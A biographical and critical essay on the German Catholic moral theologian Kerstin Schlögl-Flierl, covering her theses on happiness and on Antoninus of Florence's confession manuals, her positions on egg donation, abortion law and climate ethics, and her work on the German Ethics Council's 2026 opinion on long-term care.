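# Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl: moral theologian at Augsburg and member of the German Ethics Council

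## Who is Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl, and how did she train as a moral theologian?

Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl (born 1976) is a Catholic theologian who has been professor of moral theology at the University of Augsburg in Bavaria since 2015. Since 2020 she has also been a member of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), the independent body that advises the German parliament and government on ethical questions. She trained at the University of Regensburg, where she earned her doctorate and qualified for a professorship. She wrote one thesis on happiness in theology and contemporary fiction, and the other on the confession manuals of a fifteenth-century archbishop of Florence.

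### Moral theology

Moral theology is the branch of Catholic theology that studies right action and the good life. Many who teach it now prefer the name theological ethics. The second edition of the textbook *Moraltheologie kompakt* (2022), by Merkl, Marschütz and colleagues including Schlögl-Flierl, covers marriage, gender, homosexuality, contraception, peace, the media, technology, the environment and animals.

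A secular philosopher may work on all of these questions, but a moral theologian differs in what she can argue from. In the University of Augsburg's *Prof. Dr. Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl, Member of the German Ethics Council*, Schlögl-Flierl says her foundation is theology, by which she means the Bible, tradition and newer theological approaches. Tradition here means what the Church has taught and handed down, from the early Christian writers through the medieval theologians to councils and popes. She says that the topics change, from medical research to climate resilience, and that an ethicist must keep learning new ones, but the foundation stays the same.

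Schlögl-Flierl (2014), in *Was soll ich dir tun?*, describes how the Regensburg moral theologian Herbert Schlögel used sociologists' findings as one basis for his judgements on marriage and the family. She also reports an argument he made with Andreas-Pazifikus Alkofer that a person stands in his or her own right and also lives in relation to others. This does not mean that other people may decide who counts as a person. Relation matters because human beings depend on others most at the start of life and when they are frail at its end, so she sees the argument as relevant to disputes about embryos in the laboratory and help in dying.

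Moral theology arose from the practical need to teach priests how to hear confessions. Schlögl-Flierl (2021), in *Antoninus von Florenz (1389–1459) und seine ‘Confessionali’*, dates its start as a separate discipline to the period of the Council of Trent (1545–1563), where the Catholic Church responded to the Reformation and reorganized the training of its clergy.

### How a theologian gets a chair in Germany

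Schlögl-Flierl took the traditional route to a professorship, which requires a habilitation after the doctorate. For this further qualification, the candidate usually writes a second major thesis, often over many years in a fixed-term post. The faculty examines the thesis, hears a lecture and grants the right to teach the subject independently. The habilitation does not come with a job, so the candidate has to apply for a vacant chair, by custom at another university. Since 2002, junior professorships have offered an alternative to the habilitation.

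Professors in a state university's Catholic theology faculty also need clearance from the Church, although the state employs and pays them. In Bavaria, this requirement rests on the concordat of 1924, a treaty between the state and the Holy See. The state may appoint a professor to such a faculty only if the local bishop raises no objection, a clearance called *nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way"). The bishop also needs Rome's consent before a permanent appointment. If he later objects, on serious grounds, to a professor's teaching or moral conduct, the state must find someone else to do the teaching, but the professor keeps the rights of a state employee.

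The best-known German case arose outside Bavaria. In 1979 the Vatican withdrew Hans Küng's permission to teach as a Catholic theologian, and he stayed at the University of Tübingen as a professor outside the Catholic faculty. Moral theologians have particular reason to remember the case, because sexual ethics and the beginning of life are among the subjects on which Church authorities monitor professors' writing most closely.

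### From teacher training to the habilitation

Schlögl-Flierl first trained as a grammar-school teacher, studying German language and literature and Catholic theology at Regensburg from 1996 to 2002, according to her German Ethics Council profile, *Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl*. German grammar-school teachers normally qualify in two subjects, and both of hers reappear in her dissertation. She spent 1999–2000 at the Jesuit-run Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome.

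From 2002 to 2004 she held a doctoral scholarship from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a national foundation for gifted students. In 2004 she was a visiting scholar at Boston College, another Jesuit university, and became research assistant at the Regensburg chair of moral theology. She took her doctorate in 2006. From 2007 until she left for Augsburg in 2015, she held a fixed-term academic post (*Akademische Rätin auf Zeit*) in the Regensburg faculty. During that time she had a research stay in Vienna in 2008 and an Erasmus lectureship in Ljubljana, Slovenia, in 2012, and completed her habilitation in 2014.

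On the University of Augsburg page, she advises young women in academia to try other places, as a visiting scholar during the doctorate and for a research semester or an Erasmus lectureship afterwards. Her own path was similar. She adds that an academic also needs patience and tenacity.

In 2011, Schlögl-Flierl won the essay award of the European Society for Catholic Theology and shared the Bavarian science ministry's award for good teaching with Gabriele Zinkl. By then she had also written about teaching. The University of Augsburg's publication list includes a 2009 article with E. Stögbauer on learning diaries as a path to individual ethical education and a 2010 article with A. Flierl on the playful side of ethical thinking.

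Neither her Council profile nor the library records of the two theses name a supervisor. The obvious guess is Herbert Schlögel, whom the Catholic Academy in Bavaria's *Prof. Dr. Herbert Schlögel OP* lists as emeritus professor of moral theology at Regensburg. In the year of her habilitation, Schlögl-Flierl and Gunter M. Prüller-Jagenteufel edited the Festschrift (a volume of essays in a scholar's honour) for him. Former pupils often organise such volumes, but colleagues do too, so this doesn't confirm that he supervised her.

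Her intellectual debt to Schlögel is easier to establish. In her essay for that volume, Schlögl-Flierl discusses the sociologist Hans Joas's view that Christianity has a future in modern societies if it can keep alive an ethic of love, defend the idea of the person, show that a church can be a home for spirituality, and recover the idea of transcendence. She asks what moral theology can contribute, and looks for answers in Schlögel's work on virtue, forgiveness and reconciliation. She had just finished her own thesis on forgiveness and virtue.

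### *Das Glück*: novels and theologians on happiness

Her dissertation was published as *Das Glück* (2007), a 362-page book whose subtitle includes the phrases "literary sensors" and "theological-ethical reactions". Jochen Sautermeister reviewed it together with another dissertation on faith and happiness in *Buchbesprechungen* (2009). He wrote that she aimed to capture as many dimensions of happiness as possible and to use theology against the arbitrariness she saw in the debate, where happiness could mean more or less anything.

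After introducing the word "happiness" and its philosophical history, she turned first to theologians, from Augustine, Boethius and Thomas Aquinas through the first attempts at a theology of happiness in the 1970s to more recent Protestant and Catholic authors. From their work she concluded that a theological account of happiness has to cover suffering and unhappiness, time, individual and social ethics, faith in God, and spirituality. She also held that any happiness people reach remains provisional compared with the complete and final happiness of Christian hope.

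She then turned to prose fiction published between 1983 and 2002 by seven German-language writers, including Peter Handke and Botho Strauß. She took her reason for reading novels as an ethicist from the religious educationist Th. Schreijäck, who held that literature trains people to see and hear, and that writers detect tremors in a society as a seismograph does. She examined how the characters form an identity and what part happiness plays in that, and sorted the results using one psychological and one sociological model of happiness.

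She found that happiness appears in these texts as a surplus, something beyond ordinary life, and that people attach expectations to it that life often cannot meet. Sautermeister called this conclusion unsurprising. In the last part, she brought the novels and the theologians together in what she called an integral understanding of happiness, which has room for suffering. She left happiness itself open, as a state different from the everyday one. She thought the result could help with particular moral questions, such as those in lifestyle medicine and anti-ageing medicine, where doctors often serve wishes more than they treat disease.

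In his review, Sautermeister praised the book's clear method and tight structure, but he wondered what literary scholars would make of her premises about literature and how the theological limits on ideas of happiness could themselves be justified. The second question is more serious, because somebody who does not share the Christian hope of final happiness needs a further reason to accept that all other happiness is provisional, and a definition as open as hers rules out rather little. The book is more convincing as a description of what a theological account of happiness must include than as a way to avoid arbitrariness.

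### The confession manuals of Antoninus

Schlögl-Flierl's 2014 habilitation thesis, published in 2017 as *Moraltheologie für den Alltag* ("moral theology for everyday life"), is about Antoninus of Florence (1389–1459), a Dominican friar who became archbishop of the city in 1446 and a saint in 1523. *Antoninus von Florenz (1389–1459)* (Schlögl-Flierl, Schweiger and Müller, 2012) recounts how the reformer Giovanni Dominici thought the fifteen-year-old too frail for the order, but offered him a place if he could memorize Gratian's *Decretum*, a huge collection of church law, within a year, which he did. Antoninus never attended a university, and in his large *Summa theologica* he compared himself to an ant that gathers what others have grown. Scholars long accepted this description and classed him as a follower of Aquinas.

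By her own account in the 2021 chapter, no moral theologian in the German-speaking countries had worked on his three confession manuals before her thesis. Since there is no critical edition, she read them in the earliest printed copies she could get, which is risky because printings can differ. Schlögl-Flierl and colleagues point out that a 1483 printing from Memmingen has a shorter version of one manual, and that the specialist Hieronymus Wilms considered this version more authentic.

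Schlögl-Flierl places the manuals in a long development. From the sixth century, priests used penitential books that set an amount of fasting, alms or prayers for each sin, regardless of the sinner's intention. In the later Middle Ages came large collections of rules and legal norms, and confessors now decided the size of the penance. Manuals such as those of Antoninus were more practical and pastoral, and focused on the meeting between priest and penitent.

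Each of his three confession manuals is named after its opening words. *Omnis mortalium cura* (1429) is mostly in Italian and follows the seven capital vices: pride, greed, lust, envy, gluttony, anger and sloth. *Defecerunt* (1437–1439) is in Latin and is for priests. He wrote it because he was annoyed at how badly they heard confessions. *Curam illius habe* (1442 to about 1446) is in Italian, for simple priests with little or no Latin.

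Envy shows how the method works. The doctrine that envy is a capital vice is of little use in a confessional, where hardly anybody will say "I am envious". So in *Omnis mortalium cura* Antoninus took from Aquinas a list, going back to Gregory the Great, of five "daughter sins" of envy: hatred, sowing discord, joy at another's misfortune, sorrow at another's good fortune, and slander. Under each he put examples from daily life that a person might remember having done. A confessor who knew the list might ask a merchant whether he was glad when a rival lost a cargo, or whether he had spread a story about the rival.

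Theologians distinguished mortal sin, which breaks a person's bond with God, from venial sin, which does not. They mostly drew the line by looking at the act. This hardly works for inner sins such as envy, so late medieval authors asked how much the person had understood and how free he or she had been.

The third part of *Defecerunt* is a questionnaire for the confessor, which covers the Ten Commandments, the capital vices, and then the particular duties of married people, judges, doctors and merchants. Schlögl-Flierl and colleagues give an example of how this affects a moral judgement. Antoninus held that a man who murders his wife cannot excuse himself by his intention, since the killing is wrong in any case. He thought a lawful death sentence was right in itself, but that a judge who passes one from any motive other than justice and love acts badly. In her article *Liberation and reconciliation*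 (2012), Schlögl-Flierl followed another of the vices, pride, through the manuals and the *Summa* to examine its role in Antoninus's theology of penance.

Comparing the three books, she finds that Antoninus's approach changed. In 1429 he mainly wanted to distinguish mortal from venial sins precisely. Some fifteen years later, in *Curam illius habe*, he wrote that he was treating penance as a virtue as well as a sacrament, and he added chapters on the virtues. He framed this book with the parable of the Good Samaritan, the source of its opening words ("take care of him"). The confessor is now like a doctor at the penitent's side, and the lists of commandments and sins help people examine themselves. This is her strongest evidence against the view that Antoninus was merely a compiler, because the lists are old but he changed how he used them. With Schweiger and Müller, she is more cautious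 about his place in the history of the subject and leaves open how much he contributed to its system.

She is also careful about his fame. Bridwell Library's *Antoninus, Confessional, c. 1468* describes the Cologne first edition of *Defecerunt* and calls the work the century's most influential confession manual. By one count that Schlögl-Flierl cites, printers had issued it 71 times by 1500, in perhaps 35,000 copies. But she takes up a warning from Falk Eisermann, who studies early printing, that little can be learned about readers from such figures. Her footnotes give a good example from the Council of Trent, a century after Antoninus wrote, where it was proposed that bishops make sure their parish priests both owned a copy of *Defecerunt* and read it.

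## What has she taught and researched at Augsburg since 2015?

Schlögl-Flierl took up the chair of moral theology at Augsburg in 2015, a year after her habilitation. According to the German Ethics Council's *Prof. Dr. theol. Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl*, she joined the university hospital's clinical ethics committee that year and the university's ethics committee in 2016. At Augsburg, her research has shifted from novels and confession manuals to current disputes about care, reproductive medicine and the environment, and more recently to artificial intelligence.

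### The inaugural lecture

New professors in Germany customarily introduce themselves with a public lecture. Schlögl-Flierl gave hers on 20 January 2016 and published it as *Scientia et conscientia* (2017). The title ("knowledge and conscience") is the university's motto, and she used it as a programme for her subject. The Senate had adopted the motto in 1996, although a church historian in the Catholic theology faculty complained that it was not correct Latin. The discussion behind the motto began with the failures of universities under the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. In December 2015, a month before her lecture, the university had debated and rejected a civil clause, a commitment to keep research to peaceful purposes.

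Much of the lecture answers an objection from the philosopher Otfried Höffe. He thought appeals to conscience in science were one-sided and sometimes cynical, because each person has a different conscience and anyone who invokes it withdraws the matter from public debate. By contrast, a group can take on responsibility. Schlögl-Flierl conceded a good deal of this. She noted that the bishops at the 2015 synod on the family had turned to conscience on the most awkward subjects, such as how many children to have and whether remarried divorcees may receive communion.

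She replied that conscience is less private than Höffe assumed. Thomas Aquinas distinguished a basic awareness of good and evil, which cannot err, from *con-scientia* (literally "knowing with"), the fallible judgement about a particular situation. Following the moral theologian Hanspeter Schmitt, she held that people form this judgement by noticing others, asking questions and weighing reasons in conversation. She preferred "conscience" to "responsibility" because it ties an act to the person who does it, and she thought it was becoming harder to say who in science is responsible for what.

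Her test case was genome editing, in which scientists change the DNA of living cells with tools such as CRISPR/Cas9. She thought changes to body cells, which affect one patient, were acceptable under certain conditions. She asked whether people can assess, control and reverse the risk of any genome edit, and she doubted that anyone could yet foresee the consequences of changes to germline cells, which pass to all descendants. She also asked how strong an objection based on human dignity would be once the technical problems were solved, but did not answer.

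Her example of conscience at work was the partial moratorium that an international group of scientists called for in December 2015. The call shows that researchers voiced doubts in public, but not that such doubts restrain anyone. She herself mentioned that the first report of editing in human embryos appeared three weeks after an earlier call for a moratorium, and in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos.

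She called moral theology a bridge subject (*Brückenfach*), in which theologians draw on the findings of other disciplines and question them critically. She wanted it to work in the Church, the university and public life. She disliked being associated with a wagging finger, and listed humbler tasks: exposing hidden premises, questioning values, setting minimum standards and talking about mistakes. Her doctoral student Tim Zeelen later borrowed the motto for the title of an essay, *Scientia et conscientia*, and developed it into a proposal for a virtue-based ethics of the university itself.

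### Teaching and publications

In 2017 she and Alexander Merkl published *Moraltheologie kompakt*, a textbook for schools, universities and practical work. For the second edition she wrote the chapters on the subject's history and method, and one on egg donation.

She also directs Augsburg's interdisciplinary master's programme in environmental ethics. On her university page she says she wants to introduce students to explosive ethical issues and enable them to make decisions, and that she is happy when graduates find work at places such as NGOs. She helped set up an international doctoral programme, Environmental Thinking, with the Rachel Carson Center in Munich. Her own doctoral students have studied a wider range of topics, from the ethics of new wars to teacher training in Togo.

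On 17 November 2025 the University of Augsburg's repository held 181 entries under her name, including those from her Regensburg years. Of these, 165 were in German, 14 in English and two in Spanish. They included 85 articles, 57 book chapters, 29 reviews and five books. Her output has grown, with 129 entries dating from 2019 or later and 26 from 2024 alone. She often writes with others, most frequently Paula Ziethmann (ten entries), who works with her on AI, Merkl (eight) and Kristina Kieslinger (seven). Kieslinger took her doctorate at the chair and is now a professor of ethics in Mainz.

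### Nursing homes and planning for the end of life

Schlögl-Flierl has run an externally funded project on self-determined living in nursing homes (SeLeP) with Werner Schneider, a sociologist at Augsburg. A second project concerns advance care planning, a guided process in which people settle what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. It covers palliative care outside hospital, and its title raises the question of whether such planning amounts to self-determination, care or "process optimisation". The University of Augsburg's *Research* page lists both projects but gives no design, numbers or findings for either. She also wrote a 2019 article with Julia von Hayek on advance care planning in nursing homes.

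The question in the title is a good one. Living wills are often too vague to use in an emergency, or nobody can find them. Advance care planning is meant to solve this through a series of conversations, which German law has allowed nursing homes to offer at health insurers' expense since the end of 2015. These conversations may let a resident with early dementia keep a say in her treatment after she can no longer speak for herself. But the home also benefits, because staff make fewer emergency calls and send fewer people to hospital at night if every resident has a clear document on file. A resident who senses what would be convenient for the home may agree to it, and her signature wouldn't show whether she had agreed freely.

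### Freezing and donating eggs

Self-determination is also the main argument for social egg freezing, in which a woman has her eggs frozen for non-medical reasons so that she can try for a child later. Germany has no specific law on it. Schlögl-Flierl and Josef Franz Lindner, a professor of medical law at Augsburg, examined the ethics and law of the practice in *Kinderwunsch auf Eis gelegt* (2019), written for the Catholic monthly *Herder Korrespondenz*.

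The arguments on both sides have remained much the same. In an interview posted by IMABE (2025), a Catholic bioethics institute in Vienna, a critic objects that clinics sell the technique as insurance although it seldom leads to a child, and that it leaves individual women to solve a problem that society ought to solve by becoming more child-friendly. The ethicist Katharina Beier replies that doctors can now largely control the risks of the hormone treatment, and that the egg's age matters more for the child's health than the mother's. The critic's best point is about honest advertising, but that is a reason to regulate clinics more than to stop women, since the women who bear the risk are also the ones who hope to benefit.

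With egg donation, however, one woman undergoes the hormone treatment and the operation, and another has the child. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 prohibits the procedure, although sperm donation is legal, so couples travel to Spain or the Czech Republic for it. In *Gefährdete Gesundheit, prekäre Rechte*, Graumann estimated that 300 to 400 children a year are born in Germany after egg transfer.

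In *Kontra Eizellspende*, Kieslinger and Schlögl-Flierl (2023) argued for keeping the ban on egg donation, mainly out of concern for the donor. Donors are usually young, so they respond strongly to the hormones, and the wish to obtain many eggs conflicts with treating them gently. Nobody has done long-term studies of donors' reproductive health. A doctor normally justifies an invasive procedure by its benefit to the patient, but the donor gets no medical benefit, and someone else pays the clinic.

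Their second argument concerns autonomy. They accept that the state should not interfere in people's reproductive wishes, but doubt that this freedom includes a right to have a child at other people's expense. They also argue that people always exercise freedom within relationships and under expectations, and that those who long for a child are especially vulnerable, so listing the chances and risks and obtaining a signature is not enough. They therefore conclude that no form of counselling could remove the inequality between donors and prospective parents, and that legalisation is undesirable.

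In a statement to the Bundestag, the medical ethicist Claudia Wiesemann tested the usual objections to egg donation, including the Catholic appeal to the sacrament of marriage. Kieslinger and Schlögl-Flierl do not make that appeal. They do raise the questions of identity that may trouble a child whose genetic mother and birth mother are different women, but they refuse to treat such worries as a reason against bringing the child into existence, since that would mean judging which lives are worth living. A secular reader could follow the whole argument apart from a remark that new life is better understood as a gift, and Graumann reaches a similar view from medical ethics alone.

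The argument is weak in its comparison with the current situation. If German couples go to Spain, the ban protects potential donors in Germany but leaves Spanish donors to bear the risk. The two authors reply that legalisation would end the travel but not the inequality. That is true, but the ban does not end the inequality either, and they do not show that it leaves donors as a whole better off.

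Half a year later they returned to the question in *Was spricht aus ethischer Sicht gegen eine Legalisierung der Eizellspende?* (2024). The *Zeitschrift für medizinische Ethik* had planned the article as the case against legalisation and printed it alongside Heyder and Wiesemann's case for it, *Was spricht aus ethischer Sicht für eine Legalisierung der Eizellspende?* (2024). They added two ideas from English-language debates. Reproductive justice, which Black feminists and other feminists of colour in the United States developed in the 1990s, concerns not only individual choice but also the conditions that shape it, such as poverty and racism. Epistemic injustice is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, which happens when others give their word too little credit out of prejudice or when a society has no language for what they have been through.

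They apply the second idea to each group in turn. They take the lack of long-term studies of donors as a sign that nobody has asked these women much about their experience. Because the word "donation" suggests generosity but donors are often paid, they write of giving and receiving eggs instead. Parents face stigma over infertility and age. The few long-term studies of families found that the children develop much like others, and that telling them about their origin is better for the parents' mental health than not telling them. Kieslinger and Schlögl-Flierl note that the samples were small and that parents may have felt pressure to report success.

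They cite less reassuring evidence on the medical risks. In a Berlin analysis of 115 pregnancies after egg donation, pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, occurred in 16.1 per cent of single pregnancies and 23 per cent of twin pregnancies. Yet they warn against moving directly from such figures to a ban.

Their conclusion is much softer than in 2023. They say that a categorical rejection is not enough, and set out conditions for a legal model. Donation would have to be altruistic, modelled on living organ donation, with good counselling for everyone involved and a guarantee that children can learn their origin. Counselling should also direct a donor to social support, so that she does not give eggs because she needs money. In the earlier article they had denied that counselling could do enough. They still call it insufficient from the standpoint of social ethics, but now treat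 it as a possible condition for legalisation. They cite the earlier article only on the role of fertility clinics and do not explain the change.

The organ model has a problem that they had pointed out in 2023, which is that living organ donation requires a close personal relationship. Under such a rule, most egg donors would be sisters and friends, and family pressure would replace financial pressure. Few eggs would be donated, so many couples would presumably still go abroad.

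### Abortion law

Schlögl-Flierl's entry in IxTheo, a theological bibliography, gives the full subtitle of her article *Ungewollt schwanger* ("unintentionally pregnant"), which states its thesis. She holds that every abortion involves a conflict between the woman's right to self-determination and the protection of the unborn child's life, and that ethics cannot resolve this conflict. She therefore thinks a reform should improve section 218 of the criminal code rather than abolish it. That section makes abortion an offence, but the law exempts it from punishment in the first twelve weeks after conception if the woman has had counselling and then waited three days.

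Critics could attack this position from two sides. Official Catholic teaching treats direct abortion as always gravely wrong, so a Catholic critic may object to the idea of an unresolvable conflict, which gives independent weight to the woman's self-determination. Supporters of abolition can accept the conflict and still ask why abortion belongs in the criminal code. They may argue that if ethics cannot settle the matter, the state has less reason to threaten punishment and could require counselling under a health law. Her thesis needs a further premise to answer them, such as that only criminal law makes the unborn child's claim to protection clear enough.

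### Climate ethics

Her fullest statement on the environment is *Normative Weichenstellungen in der Klimaethik* (2024), a chapter in a volume on law in the climate crisis. In it she defends a "relational anthropocentrism", in which human beings have a special responsibility but depend on the non-human world and must be understood together with it. She contrasts this with views on which nature has value in itself and humans have no special position. Her main reason is that the climate crisis requires somebody to take responsibility deliberately, and only humans are capable of morality. This doesn't fully support her position, because defenders of nature's own value agree that rivers and wolves have no duties, and her argument leaves open whether we owe anything to wolves for their own sake.

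She describes the climate as a commons, like a village meadow where everyone may graze animals. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that each user gains by adding animals while all share the damage, so the meadow is ruined. But the economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities with clear boundaries and rules of their own often manage such resources well. The atmosphere is harder to manage because the people who cause the damage live in different places and at different times from those who suffer it. Schlögl-Flierl adds the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that people now alive are tempted to favour themselves because future generations cannot object.

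She discusses three principles for sharing the costs, based on who caused the emissions, who can afford to pay and who has profited. Under the first, the old industrial countries would pay much more if emissions were counted from the start of industrialisation rather than from 1990, by when governments knew that emissions had to fall.

She thinks that equality alone solves only part of the problem, and argues for a threshold, which links justice to the question of what a good life requires. On such a view, the priority is generally to keep everyone above a decent minimum. She applies the threshold within societies, between countries and between generations. It is attractive because it directs help first to those in danger. It is less useful for deciding between people who are all above it, as in much of the argument in rich countries over flights, heating and cars. The threshold is also hard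 to set for future generations because, as she acknowledges, we can only imagine in theory how they will want to live.

She had taken a different approach to the subject in a 2021 article on the demand for climate resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from heat, floods and other shocks. This demand raises its own problem of fairness because it requires the people exposed to the harm to adapt, whereas cutting emissions puts the burden on those who cause it.

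In the climate chapter she also rejects the idea that consumers can solve the problem by shopping differently, because individuals can choose climate-friendly products only if the conditions for it exist. She and Kieslinger argued similarly about egg donation, writing that structural problems need political solutions. Her 2016 lecture made a related point, that conscience is formed among other people. Vulnerability is prominent in her work on reproduction but much less so in the climate chapter. The more constant idea is that people make their choices within relationships and institutions, and that an ethicist who looks only at the choice will miss a good part of the problem.

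In *Moral Licensing*, Kieslinger and Schlögl-Flierl (2022) examine what individuals tell themselves about their choices. Moral licensing is psychologists' term for the way a good deed can make people feel entitled to a bad one. The paper compares some climate offsetting, in which a traveller pays for emissions to be saved elsewhere, to the sale of indulgences. An indulgence remitted the penalty that remained after a sinner had repented and been forgiven. By the early sixteenth century, some preachers were selling indulgences in a way that let buyers forget about the repentance, and the comparison refers to this abuse.

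The psychology has some experimental support. In *Guilty pleasures* (2022), Burger, Schuler and Eberling varied the order of survey questions so that some respondents thought of their climate-friendly behaviour first. People who had taken no private flights in recent years felt less guilty about eating meat when reminded of this. But the finding concerns feelings of guilt, and the respondents had given something up rather than paid for an offset.

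The comparison also has a physical limit. Nobody can repent on another person's behalf, but a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so a payment that really prevents a tonne elsewhere does cancel one. Even Klima-Kollekte, a church-linked offset provider with an interest in defending offsets, takes the charge seriously in *Kein Freikauf von Schuld* and notes that Pope Francis made it too. *CO2-Kompensation* (Ehret, Elsner and colleagues, 2024) answers most of the charge by setting out an order: avoid emissions first, then reduce them, and pay only for what is left.

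## What does she do on the German Ethics Council and in church bodies?

Schlögl-Flierl joined the German Ethics Council in 2020 and began her second term in October 2024. Her best-documented work there is on long-term care, on which the Council published an opinion in December 2026. She also advises the German bishops on bioethics and is a corresponding member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's academy for bioethics and human life. Critics of the Council's make-up ask whether people with such ties to a church should advise the state.

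### How the Council works

The Bundestag, the German parliament, created the Council through the Ethics Council Act of 2007, and the first members met in April 2008. The Deutscher Ethikrat's introductory leaflet from 2020, *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor*, sets out the legal task. The Council follows the ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that research raises, especially in the life sciences, and considers the likely consequences for individuals and society. It must inform the public and encourage debate, write nonbinding opinions and recommendations for lawmakers, and work with ethics councils abroad. It can choose a topic itself, or the Bundestag or the government can ask for an opinion. The Bundestag's president requested the 2026 ad hoc opinion on children online.

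The Act provides for 26 members, who together represent scientific, medical, theological, philosophical, ethical, social, economic and legal concerns. The Bundestag and the federal government each propose half of them. The president of the Bundestag appoints them for four years and can reappoint them once. Their positions are honorary, and they may not belong to a federal or state parliament or government.

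The Council has often had empty seats. In April 2020 the Bundestag confirmed only eleven of thirteen candidates, which left 24 members. In June 2024 it rejected the nominee of the AfD, a far-right party, which left 25. By July 2026 the Council had 23 members, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's newsletter, *Infobrief* (2026).

At a public hearing, Helmut Frister, the criminal lawyer who chairs the Council, described how it usually produces an opinion (transcript: Deutscher Ethikrat, *Ethische Herausforderungen in der häuslichen und stationären Langzeitpflege*, 2026). All the members first discuss a topic in plenary sessions, which took about half a year for long-term care. They then set up a working group, led by a spokesperson, which writes the text and brings its results back to the plenary. Members who disagree can say so in the published opinion. An opinion is therefore a negotiated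 text, and a member who supports it need not agree with every argument in it.

### Her two terms

Schlögl-Flierl first served on the Council that began sitting on 28 May 2020. The German Ethics Council (2024) announced her reappointment from 10 October 2024. It listed the Bundestag's and the government's nominees together in alphabetical order, so the announcement doesn't show which of the two proposed her. A four-year term from spring 2020 would have ended in spring 2024, so her second term seems to have started about half a year late. It should end in October 2028, and the law doesn't allow a third term.

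She wrote her first statement of aims after six months on the Council, which she had come to know as a committed community of debate and learning. As a moral theologian, she wanted to contribute normative competence (the ability to judge what ought to be done) and interdisciplinary thinking. She planned to focus on the vulnerability of different groups and on how people make ethical decisions responsibly.

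Her second statement, in the Deutscher Ethikrat's 2024 leaflet of the same name, *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor*, is more about the Council's public role. She wanted the Council to offer orientation in public debates about ethics in a time of loss and crisis. She also wanted more opportunities for all citizens to take part, and pointed to the Council's webinars for members of parliament and the public and to a conference with school students.

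The German Ethics Council's profile of Schlögl-Flierl lists four areas of focus: the self-determination and dignity of vulnerable people, the beginning and end of life, the environment and climate, and AI. In 2022 she and Muna Tatari, a Muslim theologian who was also on the Council, published a chapter on vulnerability in Christian–Islamic dialogue.

Three of the Council's texts from her first term relate to these interests. In April 2022 the Council looked back on the COVID-19 measures and proposed ethical criteria for decisions in a pandemic. It treated vulnerability as something all people share and some situations increase, rather than as a trait of only the old and the sick.

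The Council's September 2022 opinion on suicide followed a 2020 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court. The court struck down a criminal ban on organised help with suicide, because the right to a self-determined death includes the freedom to seek help. The Council discussed what makes a decision to end one's life free and responsible, and how society can prevent suicides.

In its 2024 opinion on climate justice, the Council argued for the same kind of threshold, at the same three levels, as Schlögl-Flierl did in her chapter on climate ethics that year. The overlap does not show who influenced whom. The chapter is the better guide to her view because the whole Council issued the opinion.

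Schlögl-Flierl's part in the Council's democracy conference in Weimar on 17 June 2026 fits her wish for more public participation. After talks on the failure of the Weimar Republic, populism and trust in the state, participants could choose among six workshops on site. In one, they debated whether a rejected asylum seeker should be allowed to stay, and re-enacted the court case. In another, they spoke for wild boar and for a virus that infects them. Schlögl-Flierl looked back on the workshops with Jürgen Kaube, one of the publishers of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. People from the University of Augsburg ran three of the six, on productive arguing, on AI and democracy with Lego bricks, and on a village facing climate change. She may well have helped to bring them in, though the newsletter doesn't say so.

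### The long-term care opinion

On 23 January 2025 Schlögl-Flierl and three other members, the nursing scholar Annette Riedel, the philosopher Mark Schweda and the palliative physician Winfried Hardinghaus, proposed an opinion on long-term care to the Council. In their slides, *Das Wohl der pflegebedürftigen Menschen und der Pflegenden* (Riedel, Schlögl-Flierl and colleagues, 2025), they argued that the number of people needing care was rising faster than the supply of carers, and that adequate care was no longer secure. The timing was good because several laws on nurses' training and powers were also under way.

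They had to explain why another opinion was necessary, because the Council had already written about hospitals, coercion in care, care robots, the pandemic and suicide. They answered that none of these texts had dealt with the value of care itself. They wanted to correct what they called reductionist views and describe care as bodily and emotional work within a relationship, in a "caring society". They also wanted to consider the well-being of both the people receiving care and their carers, including nurses and relatives.

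According to the German Ethics Council's project page, *Long-term care*, the working group had eight members. Riedel was its spokesperson, and Schlögl-Flierl and Schweda were her deputies. Hardinghaus and two lawyers, Frauke Rostalski and Gregor Thüsing, were also members. The group wanted to oppose a purely financial view of care, but it included two economists, Nils Goldschmidt and Achim Wambach, who could work out what care would cost.

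Schlögl-Flierl moderated the first half of the public hearing on 22 January 2026. Three experts spoke for 15 minutes each and then took questions for an hour. Christine Vogler, president of the German Nursing Council, called nursing "structurally invisible" because nurses have no voice of their own on the committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers that sets many of the health system's rules. Vogler gave the example of an old woman who is sent home early from hospital. The local care service is overstretched and the family is exhausted, so a single nurse is left with full responsibility but too little information and time. Nurses who repeatedly have to work below their own standards suffer what researchers call moral distress.

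Vera Lux, who heads the professional association for nurses, cited a forecast that the number of people needing care will rise from 5.6 to 7.6 million by 2055. Manfred Schmidt, who chairs the residents' council at the nursing home where he lives, warned that investors increasingly see care as a source of returns.

In the second half, the economist Georg Cremer rejected calls for Germany's long-term care insurance, which pays only part of the costs, to cover them in full. He understood why well-off people would rather leave their money to their children than spend it on their own care, but did not think it was the welfare state's job to protect heirs. He also feared that full insurance could lower the quality of care.

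The Council published the opinion, *Langzeitpflege als gesellschaftliche Verantwortung* ("long-term care as a responsibility of society"), on 2 December 2026. It has 31 recommendations and runs to more than 100 pages, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher Ethikrat sieht Pflege als "Prüfstein unserer Gesellschaftspolitik"* (2026). A photograph in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ethikrat* (2026) shows Schlögl-Flierl at the presentation in Berlin with Riedel, Goldschmidt and Frister. Schweda had left the Council when his term ended in June.

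In its press release, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2026) starts from care ethics, which is based on the fact that people depend on each other, and from the capability approach, which judges a society by what people are actually able to do and be. The Council derives from these a minimum standard of dignity, self-determination, well-being and participation for both carers and those they care for, which must be met even when resources are scarce.

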